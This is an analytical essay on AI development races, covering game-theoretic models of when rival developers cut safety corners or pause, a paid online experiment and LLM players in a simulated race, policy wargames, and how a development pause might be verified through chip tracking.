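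A laggard deploys early if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of success. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful that it understood better, and the danger would fall. A laggard with less enmity or a poorer chance of success waits. If that laggard catches up, the danger rises because it becomes willing to deploy. The leader may add to the danger by deploying early itself to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

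Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state that learns it is well behind to lose interest in cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues agree if the state has almost no chance of winning, but think a state that is behind and still capable can be the more dangerous competitor. A published estimate of the American lead might therefore persuade Chinese leaders either that rushing is pointless or that it is their only chance. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which the leading state pauses for fear of a catastrophe and the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some support, since players' position in the race affected how safely they played.

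Stafford and colleagues caution against treating their result as a general reason for other countries to help a frustrated laggard catch up. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model lower enmity never increases the danger.

### What the models leave out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and no team can gain on a rival or react to a rival's choices. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this structure. They also fix in advance what each state knows, so no state can decide to publish its results or spy on its rival. They name both as subjects for further work, along with agreements in which each side's conduct depends on the other's.

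In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state can wait in the hope of learning more, but its decisions depend only on what the two states currently know about the technology. So it cannot reward a rival for earlier restraint or punish one for breaking a promise. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, model developers that watch each other and respond.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended the model of Armstrong and colleagues by having every company commit, before the race, to giving away part of any enormous profit it makes from AI. Losing then matters less, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. With public information and enmity (e) of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses safety of 0.2 without a pledge, and 0.4 if each company has pledged half of the prize to causes it values as much as its own profit.

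Bova and colleagues found that companies rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities, although a company that finds it is ahead might be expected to regret joining. They also found that the range of pledges worth joining is often wider once companies have this knowledge. This is encouraging for anyone who wants both openness and pledges. However, their calculation assumes that the winner pays, and they acknowledge that a company with such powerful technology might be able to obstruct the courts.

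Of these race models, only Fudenberg and Koh's includes monitoring. The information hazard comes from knowing how capable a rival is, so it is not an argument against letting rivals see that a developer has slowed down, which would help in an assurance game. In practice, the two kinds of information may be hard to separate, because an evaluator who confirms a slowdown may have to publish figures that also show the developer's progress. Armstrong and colleagues noted the opposite difficulty, that secrecy about capability can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

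In the models, public information is also exact and everyone believes it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could study the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. Both might then take less care than the facts justified, or go to war because each expected to win. Publishing more benchmark scores would not necessarily bring their estimates closer.

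### Whether the AI race is decisive

Decisiveness is easy to confuse with the size of the prize. Rendall and colleagues review the debate over whether the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the others. Some analysts fear that such a state could find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and others expect spies to erase any lead. That debate is about how bad it is to lose, which is enmity in the models. Even when the prize is enormous, decisiveness can be low if a slight lead gives a developer little more than an even chance of winning.

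The market for AI models in 2026 doesn't look very decisive. First place keeps changing hands, and Anthropic returned to it even after holding back Mythos. In Gan's model, a two-month lead over a single rival wins only about 54 percent of the time. Gan assumed this level of decisiveness rather than measuring it. The chance of catastrophe in the model is 75 percent at that level, but it would be 49 percent if the contest were half as decisive and 81 percent if it were twice as decisive.

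The argument that the race is highly decisive rests on AI improving AI. A company with slightly better models could use them to do research faster, so its lead would grow instead of being competed away. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI, so this has begun to some extent. No company has yet pulled far ahead, perhaps because several are accelerating together. The race is probably not very decisive now but could become so near the end, as the race for the atomic bomb did. If so, the argument for openness is stronger today than it will be later, when developers may be tempted to rely on disclosure habits formed in a safer period.

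Developers' behavior depends on how decisive they believe the race is, whether or not they are right. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that confident talk of rapid progress is a sign that competitors believe small leads will matter. In 2023 they thought such talk about human-level AI might be hype, and cited experts who expected human-level AI to take decades. In January 2026 Amodei expected it within a year or two. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state that doubted small leads mattered might still cut corners if it thought its rival believed they did.

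This is a reason for developers to be careful about what kind of information they publish. The leading American companies are so close together that an exact ranking of their best internal models, which METR was careful not to give, would show several of them that they were nearly level. A report that one company was two years ahead would be less likely to start a scramble, at least among rivals with no realistic chance of catching up.

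Information about the technology can matter as much as information about a rival. Roussel and colleagues found that states are more willing to race when they are confident that superintelligence can be built, and more willing to pause when they are unsure. Competitors learned from OpenAI's loss record how far it had got and that its methods were still producing rapid gains, which is a reason to try the same methods.

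## How people and simulated developers behave when they see that they are behind

The race models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues assume that each competitor works out the best response to the others. When a rival pulls ahead, real people might instead panic, give up or carry on as before. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this by paying online participants to run imaginary companies in a race, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

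### A race for two pounds

The volunteers came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and 340 of them finished. They got £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on their points. The software paired each player with an anonymous rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

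Only winners and tied players could suffer for having taken risks. They faced a setback that wiped out all their points from the race, with a probability of

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. A loser kept the points from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe, and one player's setback did not hurt the other.

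Each race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so players couldn't wait for a known last round to take more risk. Between rounds, the screen showed what both players had just chosen, the points and risk built up so far, and the state of the race. No real developer knows this much about what a rival is doing. Every player saw this information, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a rival makes people more careful.

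For players who never changed their choice, these were the expected points in a race of average length with a maximum risk of 60 percent:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player always Safe** | 59 | 5 |
| **Player always Unsafe** | 49 | 27 |

Players could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, so a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe. The risk was only 7 percent, and the expected payoff was 103 points. The race was therefore as decisive as the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where close rivals who can see each other drop nearly all their precautions. This looks like an assurance game, in which a player who sees a rival holding back should do the same, only if switching is ignored.

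### What made players take risks

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The experimenters had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60. One reason may be that a single Unsafe choice was still advantageous at 90 percent, worth about 99 points against a rival who always chose Safe.

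The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after players in the first two groups had not behaved as the original model predicted. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in this group but only 23 percent of those in the 60 percent group. The eight-point difference in risk-taking may therefore partly reflect differences between the players.

Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice barely predicted who would take risks in the race.

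The experimenters then looked for other explanations in the record of each race. The table gives their estimates as the probability of choosing Unsafe for a player who chose Safe in the previous round and would otherwise have an even chance of choosing Unsafe now. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a link this strong.

| Difference in the player's situation | Chance of choosing Unsafe | Statistical evidence |
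|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 65% | Strong (p = 0.002) |
| Player is one step behind, and both chose Safe in the previous round | 57% | Borderline (p = 0.048) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 55% | Weak (p below 0.1) |
| Maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | 45% | None |
| Player picked the riskiest gamble instead of the safest | 47% | None |

The experiment's title rests on the second row, which is weak evidence for it. The link between being behind and taking risks is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that ignores the previous round's combination of choices, leaders also take slightly more risks. This is partly because choosing Unsafe puts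 a player ahead, so the leaders at any moment include many habitual risk-takers.

If players who fall behind do take more risks, they may be responding to the game's scoring rather than to fear. A player who is sure to lose cannot suffer a setback and earns 1.4 points more per round by choosing Unsafe. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, the loser could even expect to score more than the winner. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Safe once and Unsafe from then on stayed half a step behind and could expect about 17 points, while the winner could expect about 12. In a real AI race, unlike in the game, a developer that was behind and dropped its precautions could cause a disaster that harmed everyone, including itself.

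The rival's last move is a better-supported explanation for players' choices, and it fits many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which many people copy what the other player just did. The evidence is still correlational. In the analysis the experimenters had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was about half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

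### How unsafe development spreads by imitation

The experiment adapts a model from Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers race for supremacy in some field of AI, a prize worth B. In each round they also share a market worth b, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1, so it finishes in W rounds. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds, but it loses everything with probability p.

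Nobody in the model plans ahead. A population of developers races in pairs, and from time to time one of them compares its average payoff with another's. It copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × the other's advantage in payoff))

where β is the strength of imitation. With β = 0.1, a developer copies one that is doing 10 points better 73 percent of the time. Successful strategies spread in this way even if nobody understands why they succeed.

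If the race is short and the prize is so large that market earnings hardly matter, the average payoffs per round are roughly as follows.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | B/2W | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p) × sB/W | (1 − p) × sB/2W |

The speed s multiplies the unsafe payoffs because a faster developer collects the prize in fewer rounds. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is more than (1 − p)s/2, which means

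p > 1 − 1/s

Which strategy spreads depends on how each does against a mixture of rivals. If half the rivals are safe and half unsafe, safe development does better when 1/2 is more than (1 − p) × 3s/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, as in the experiment, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below a risk of 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and the developers are better off for it. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads. In between, unsafe development spreads although everyone would earn more if all were safe. At a risk of 60 percent, for example, two safe developers each earn 0.5 × B/W and two unsafe ones each earn 0.3 × B/W, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 0.6 × B/W.

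Some developers in the model start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This doesn't help them in a short race, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and copying it only keeps the gap from growing. More competitors make things worse, because one unsafe developer can win the prize from all the careful ones.

In a long race, where market earnings matter more than the prize, Han and colleagues found that developers can instead be too careful. With b = 4, c = 1 and nobody checking on safety, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones as long as the risk is below 50 percent. But the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival spreads once the risk passes 25 percent. This result depends on a questionable detail in the formulas, which leave out the risk of a setback for a developer that turns unsafe in response to its rival. If it ran the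 same risk as any other unsafe developer, both thresholds would be 50 percent.

In this model, unsafe development counts as harmful only if it lowers the developers' own earnings. If the model also counted harm to people outside the race, unsafe development would be harmful at much lower levels of risk. The simulated developers also respond only to a rival's last move, not to being behind. The 2026 experiment was based on this model but tested how people respond to being behind, which the model doesn't include.

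For the experiment, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. With strong imitation, this version of the model predicts unsafe play in 99, 98 and 2 percent of rounds at the three levels of risk, whereas the volunteers played unsafe in 64, 56 and 56 percent. To get close to the volunteers' figures, the researchers had to add frequent random changes of strategy and set β so low that a 10-point advantage raises the chance of copying only from 50 to 52.5 percent. A model with that much noise can fit the data without explaining much about why people behaved as they did.

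### AI models as players

Pham, Han and colleagues had AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the human volunteers chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most of the models tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people varied much more. The exception was GPT-5.4-nano, whose play fit none of the common patterns about half the time.

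The models responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this result is distorted, as in the human data, because players who take more risks end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano played almost the same way in every position.

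A few words about the executive's willingness to take risks changed the models' behavior far more than their place in the race did. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but forecasts of company behavior based on AI players would mostly reflect the choice of model and prompt.

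### Games with policy experts

Former officials and AI researchers, who know more about the subject than online volunteers, have also taken part in simulated AI races. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, teams play the United States, China and AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

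The volunteers in the online experiment could change only their own speed, while the experts chose to slow their rival. An experiment that offers only Safe and Unsafe may therefore leave out what a government is most likely to do when it worries about its lead. But the experts' choice was one decision in one session. The moderator ruled that the risk of invasion was higher, which is evidence of what the game's designers believe, not of what China would do.

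The research organization RAND has run a larger series. Rich Girven writes that it held 52 two-hour sessions in a year with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each session used one of nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per session. Each exercise opens with a crisis for American security or the economy, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

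RAND designed these sessions to help the United States prepare, and they are better suited to finding gaps in a plan than to measuring how rivals react to each other. To learn whether being behind makes officials reckless, RAND would have to give otherwise identical groups different reports of who was ahead and compare their decisions. The 52 sessions cover nine scenarios, which would leave only about six sessions per scenario to compare.

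### How much this reveals about companies and states

The online experiment's game differs from the AI race in ways that change the best move, which is probably a more serious problem than the small amounts of money involved. In the game, a lead of half a step wins everything, while the leading AI companies have swapped places several times without any of them being ruined. Only the winner of the game faces the danger, and players can't talk, sign an agreement or build a reputation that lasts beyond ten rounds. The small prizes may matter less because people copy each other's moves in many repeated games, and a larger prize would not necessarily stop them.

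A company also decides differently from one person at a screen. Its managers have weeks to think and safety staff who can object, but also investors who may punish a delay. Apparently nobody has run the same game with both volunteers and executives or officials to see which of these opposing pressures is stronger. The experiment's percentages are therefore no basis for predicting how often a developer would cut corners.

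The finding about the rival's last move is the most likely to carry over to real developers, because it doesn't depend on any special feature of the game. If it does carry over, a developer that visibly cuts corners makes its rivals more likely to do the same, and visible restraint may spread too. Players had software that reliably showed them their rival's choice, but Anthropic's competitors had only the company's word for its six-week delay, so their failure to match it isn't a fair test of whether restraint spreads. The volunteers' behavior isn't encouraging either, since they chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they could see every move their rival had made.

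## How quickly a rival's slowdown must be seen for restraint to hold

Unlike the volunteers in the online experiment, a developer may learn of a rival's slowdown months late or never, and until then it has little reason to slow down too. In two papers, *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine how long this delay can be before restraint fails.

### When stopping is final

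In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two equal firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and they can keep earning from what they have built.

For example, each firm's yearly profit might be

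exp(α × own technology − β × rival's technology)

where technology is measured in years of development, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. A firm's own work then raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's work lowers it at 40 percent a year. If both keep developing, both profits grow at 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in this example, because nobody has measured the real ones.

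Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, we can find where the race ends by backward induction, working out the last decision first and reasoning back to the earlier ones.

A firm whose rival has already stopped makes the last decision. If it continues, its profit grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, but it risks losing everything at the hazard rate. It therefore continues until the hazard rate reaches 0.5, after about 2.3 years.

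Now suppose both firms are still developing at that point. If A stops, B sees this and stops too, because its rival has stopped. A can therefore end the race at once. If A continues instead, its best case is that B stands still while A advances. Even then, the extra profit would not be worth the risk, as the last decision showed, and A does worse still if B also advances. So A stops, and B stops for the same reason, which means there is no equilibrium in which the firms go past this threshold.

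With this profit formula, the firms don't stop before the hazard rate reaches 0.5 either. If one stopped at 0.3, its rival would carry on to 0.5 anyway. Both would do better if they could commit to stopping at 0.1, because beyond that point the danger outweighs the 10 percent growth they get from advancing together. Between 0.1 and 0.5 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only above 0.5 does it become an assurance game, where seeing the other side stop is enough. So even with perfect information about each other, the firms stop much later than either would like, and they run a 44 percent chance of disaster on the way from 0.1 to 0.5.

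### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose the hazard rate has now reached 0.6 and stays there, which means a 45 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. The firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.3 a year. The value of each course of action, in multiples of the current yearly profit, is then:

- **Both race forever:** 1/(0.3 + 0.6 − 0.1) = 1.25. Profits grow at 0.1 a year, but discounting and the hazard count against them.
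- **One stops and the other never notices:** 1/(0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.77 for the firm that stopped. Its profit shrinks at 0.4 a year and the danger continues.
- **One stops and the other matches it at once:** 1/0.3 = 3.33. Profits stay level and the danger is over.

In practice the rival notices after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it notices at a constant rate ω, so the average detection lag is 1/ω years. Stopping first is then worth

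(1 + ω/r) / (r + hazard + β + ω)

The numerator is what the firm receives, which is its current profit of 1 plus, at rate ω, a safe future worth 1/r. The denominator adds the rates at which discounting, disaster, the rival's progress and detection end the waiting period or reduce its value. At ω = 0.3 the formula gives 1.25, the same as racing forever, so stopping first beats racing only if the average lag is under about 3.3 years.

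| Average detection lag | Chance of disaster before the rival notices | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 75% | 1.11 |
| 3.3 years | 67% | 1.25 |
| 1 year | 38% | 1.88 |
| 3 months | 13% | 2.70 |
| 1 month | 5% | 3.08 |

If firms take longer than 3.3 years to detect that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. Each firm expects its rival to keep racing until it sees the firm stop, which would take too long for stopping first to be worthwhile. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop, so slow detection makes disaster possible but not certain. With a shorter lag, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example.

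A lag just under 3.3 years would still be very dangerous, since disaster would usually strike before a firm learned that its rival had slowed down. Stopping first is worthwhile at that point only because the alternative is certain disaster. The 3.3-year limit also depends heavily on the inputs. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, with r = 0.1, a hazard rate of 1 and β = 0.25, firms can tolerate an average lag of 15 years. In the example here, a firm that discounted the future twice as heavily would need to learn of a rival's slowdown within 1.7 years. Greater danger and fiercer competition both make a longer lag tolerable, because they lower the value of racing more than the value of stopping.

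Even with fast detection, each firm would rather stop second. At an average lag of three months, the firm that stops first gets 2.70, while a rival that develops until it sees the stop gets 3.26. This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first. Silence makes this worse, because a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived. But at a lag of one month, stopping second is worth only 0.22 more than stopping first, and every month of holding out hurts both firms. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast, the firms overshoot the threshold by an amount roughly proportional to the average lag.

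### How much trust restraint needs

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees. They call such a firm crazy, but a firm whose leaders thought the danger was slight would behave in the same way. With an average lag of two years, the example gives these values:

| What the firm does | If the rival is rational | If the rival never stops |
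|---|---|---|
| Stops on a date when a rational rival also stops | 3.33 | 0.77 |
| Goes past that date until it sees that the rival has stopped | 2.96 | 1.25 |
| Stops first, and a rational rival follows on noticing | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Races forever, and so does the rival | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Stopping on the shared date beats waiting for proof only if the firm thinks its rival is at least 56 percent likely to be rational. Stopping first beats racing forever only if the firm puts that chance above 67.5 percent.

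When trust is below 56 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms are rational and would have stopped for each other. Between 56 and 67.5 percent, rational firms may stop together or race forever. Neither will stop first, so the outcome depends largely on whether both expect to stop on the same date. Above 67.5 percent, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems set to race forever, so it can't be certain that both will keep racing. The chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 27 percent at 80 percent trust, and at most 5 percent at 90 percent trust.

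Faster detection makes it harder for two firms to stop together without proof, but easier for one to stop first and the other to follow. If the average detection lag falls from two years to six months, waiting for proof becomes worth 3.19, nearly as much as stopping on the shared date. A firm then needs 78 percent trust to stop on that date without proof, up from 56 percent. Stopping first becomes worth 2.32, so a firm needs only 31 percent trust to do it.

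Faster detection can undermine restraint if it is fast enough to keep rivals from stopping together but too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. With Fudenberg and Koh's parameters, two firms that each see an 8 percent chance that the other is rational can still stop together when the average detection lag is three years. When the lag is one year, each would rather wait for proof, so neither stops first and both keep racing. When it is three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

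This reversal affects only a narrow band of trust, from about 7 to 12 percent with the paper's parameters and from about 54 to 59 percent in the example used here. It is a weak argument for keeping rivals uninformed and a better one for improving detection a lot instead of a little. Trust and detection also can't fully replace each other. In the example, a firm needs 19 percent trust before it will slow down first, even with instant detection, and endless racing remains possible even with complete trust if the average lag is above 3.3 years.

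### When firms can slow down and resume

Real developers can restart a training program, so a firm that stops can still threaten to resume. This undermines the backward induction in *Racing to Ruin*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm change its speed at any time, while the safety threshold advances at speed g. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

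Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and suppose that the hazard rate is constant whenever either goes above it. If both pace, they advance at speed g without danger, and their profits grow at g(α − β). Pacing together is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. Racing together is worth

1 / (r + hazard − (α − β))

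Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the bottom line of its formula is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + hazard − (α − β), so hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to g. A firm that slows down alone gives up more. It loses (1 − g)α of growth from its own work and gets nothing back, because its rival is still advancing. That larger figure is the second cutoff. With α and β as before and g = 0.4, the regions are:

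| Hazard rate above the threshold | Chance of disaster per year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | Below 6% | Only racing |
| 0.06 to 0.30 | 6% to 26% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.30 | Above 26% | Only pacing |

These results are for firms that respond only to the current state of capability and safety, not to the history of the race.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing but may still race. At a hazard rate of 0.2, pacing is worth 3.85 and racing 2.5. But if a firm is level with a rival that always races, it gains no safety by slowing down, because the rival then sets the frontier. A firm that is slightly ahead gains some safety until the rival catches up, but it loses its lead. Fudenberg and Koh work out a case in which a leader paces until its rival draws level and then races again. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. The loss is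 only 1.5 percent, but a profit-maximizing firm would still race.

Firms can also support pacing by basing their choices on what both have done so far. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, but if either ever races, both race forever after. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat to race is credible in the middle region because racing is the best response there to a rival that races. The threat sustains pacing whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

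Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the first cutoff falls from 0.06 to 0.02 and the second from 0.30 to 0.10, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. Pacing firms then speed up, as the developers in Gan's model do, but only as fast as safety allows.

Restraint can also come too late, because firms above the threshold remain in danger while they pause. At a hazard rate of 0.2, a pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 2.6 years. Once two firms are more than about one year of full-speed development past the threshold, both would rather keep racing, although they would have preferred to pace from the beginning.

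A long lead causes a similar problem. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds at the threshold while the follower races until it catches up. With the same numbers, a leader at the threshold will accept this only if it is less than about 1.6 years of development ahead. With a longer lead, its rival would reduce its profits for too long before mutual pacing began. Amodei argues, by contrast, that a longer lead leaves more room to slow down. The two claims can both be right, because Amodei wants to slow down without losing the lead, while the leader in this model has to give it up.

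The model includes only the two firms' profits, so an outcome that suits them may also be dangerous for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh found an equilibrium that earns both firms more than pacing, in which one firm races while the other waits, and they take turns. In the example, this equilibrium exists at a hazard rate of 0.15. The firms cooperate successfully, but they repeatedly push past the safety threshold.

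### Progress that rivals cannot see

Grim triggers depend on each developer noticing when its rival deviates. Developers' internal models are ahead of their public ones, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag of L years. A new model earns nothing, creates no danger and stays invisible to the rival until the lag has passed.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing then has L years before its rival can respond. By that time it is (1 − g)L ahead, and since both firms race from then on, it keeps that lead. With a lag of one year and g = 0.4, the lead is 0.6 years of development. The cheat's profits are then 27 percent higher than if both had started racing together. For a constant hazard, cheating is worth

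(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

where a = r + hazard − α + βg and b = r + hazard − α + β. The first part is what the firm earns while its rival still paces, and the second is what it earns once the rival has found out. Pacing holds as long as this total is no more than the value of pacing together, which is 3.85 in the example.

| Hazard rate | Longest deployment lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
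| 0.07 | 2 months |
| 0.10 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 19 months |
| 0.20 | 33 months |

Pacing cannot hold at a hazard rate below 0.06, however short the lag in seeing a rival's progress, but it can hold with any lag at 0.30 or above. Between those rates, firms need to see each other's progress fastest when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. In this example, a three-month lag, which METR's November report suggests is realistic, would rule out pacing at a hazard rate of 0.07 but not at 0.10.

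Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an embedded evaluator. Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, these firms can punish a rival they see abandoning restraint, so visibility helps preserve restraint that is already in place. It would help much less if the firms were simply racing.

The real lag may do more damage than the simulated one. Developers use unreleased models to write code and run experiments, so a secret racer could increase its lead faster than the formula allows.

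Both papers also assume a fixed top speed of development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that pause development while their computing power keeps growing. If one secretly restarted, it could advance faster than before, leaving the other less time to respond even though the gap between them had not changed. Monitoring therefore has to become stricter as the pause goes on, and its burden on one country may eventually outweigh what that country gains from cooperating. In the example above, if stockpiled chips doubled the top speed, a year of hidden racing would produce a lead equal to 1.6 years of development at the old top speed, instead of 0.6.

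### More rivals, disputed danger and a shared disaster

The backward induction in *Racing to Ruin* works for any number of firms if each sees every stop immediately. The last firm still developing would stop, so the one before it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first. When trust is imperfect, the number of firms matters much more, because the danger remains if even one never stops. If a developer gives each of nine rivals an independent 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all nine are willing is only 39 percent. A holdout far behind the others would matter less until it neared the frontier.

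In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. They find that consolidation can help in some environments. The firms in their model decide only once, so the result doesn't show whether a larger group of firms would do better if they could watch and respond to each other.

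In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all firms know the hazard rate, but real developers disagree about it. In the example where stopping is final, a firm that believes the rate is 0.6 will stop if its rival does. A firm that believes it is 0.4 will keep racing whatever its rival does, and better detection would not change that.

Sharing evidence of the danger might help, but a rival may suspect a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs, each with a private warning system, that choose whether to disclose what they find. Labs that fear losing their position set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even compelling warnings fail to trigger joint action. A lab can also damage trust in the labs' shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. If a leading lab calls for a slowdown because of alarming results in its own tests, rivals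 may therefore distrust those results even if they are sound.

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous after both firms stop. Stopping would then prevent only further increases in the hazard, so a severe but steady danger would give the firms no reason to stop. In the example, they would race forever at a constant hazard rate of 0.6. If the rate doubled every year, they would stop at about 0.78 instead of 0.5. Firms that already live with a high risk of ruin have less future profit to protect.

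*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner takes nearly everything, the prospect of a disaster that hits both firms alike does not favor restraint. In a simplified version, suppose that whoever deploys first runs a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe in which both firms lose C, and otherwise wins a prize. If A deploys first, it expects 80 percent of the prize minus 20 percent of C. If B deploys first, A still expects to lose 20 percent of C but has no chance at the prize. Deploying first is therefore better for A by 80 percent of the prize, however large C is, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter A.

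The catastrophe cancels out because A is comparing its own deployment with B's. If neither deployed, A would avoid the risk altogether, and the size of C would matter again. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have that option because one firm can lead the other to stop by stopping first. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether developers believe joint restraint is possible. A developer that can't see whether its rival has stopped has little reason to believe this, and may act as though somebody is bound to deploy.

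## What an agreement must make visible, and how it can be checked

Suppose two countries agree to stop building more capable AI for a few years while safety research catches up. A government that wanted to cheat could train a model in a secret data center. It could train one in a declared data center and claim the chips were serving customers. Or it could avoid large training runs and have a small team look for better algorithms, so that its chips would achieve more once it broke the agreement.

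The other side therefore needs to know where the AI chips are, where new ones go, what the known chips are doing and what researchers are working on. Verification means checking these things by agreed methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Governments have barely begun that effort. In November 2026 American and Chinese officials were still discussing how to warn each other about AI safety problems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

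### Finding the chips

New chips are easiest to track because so few companies can make them. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. An agency could register each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

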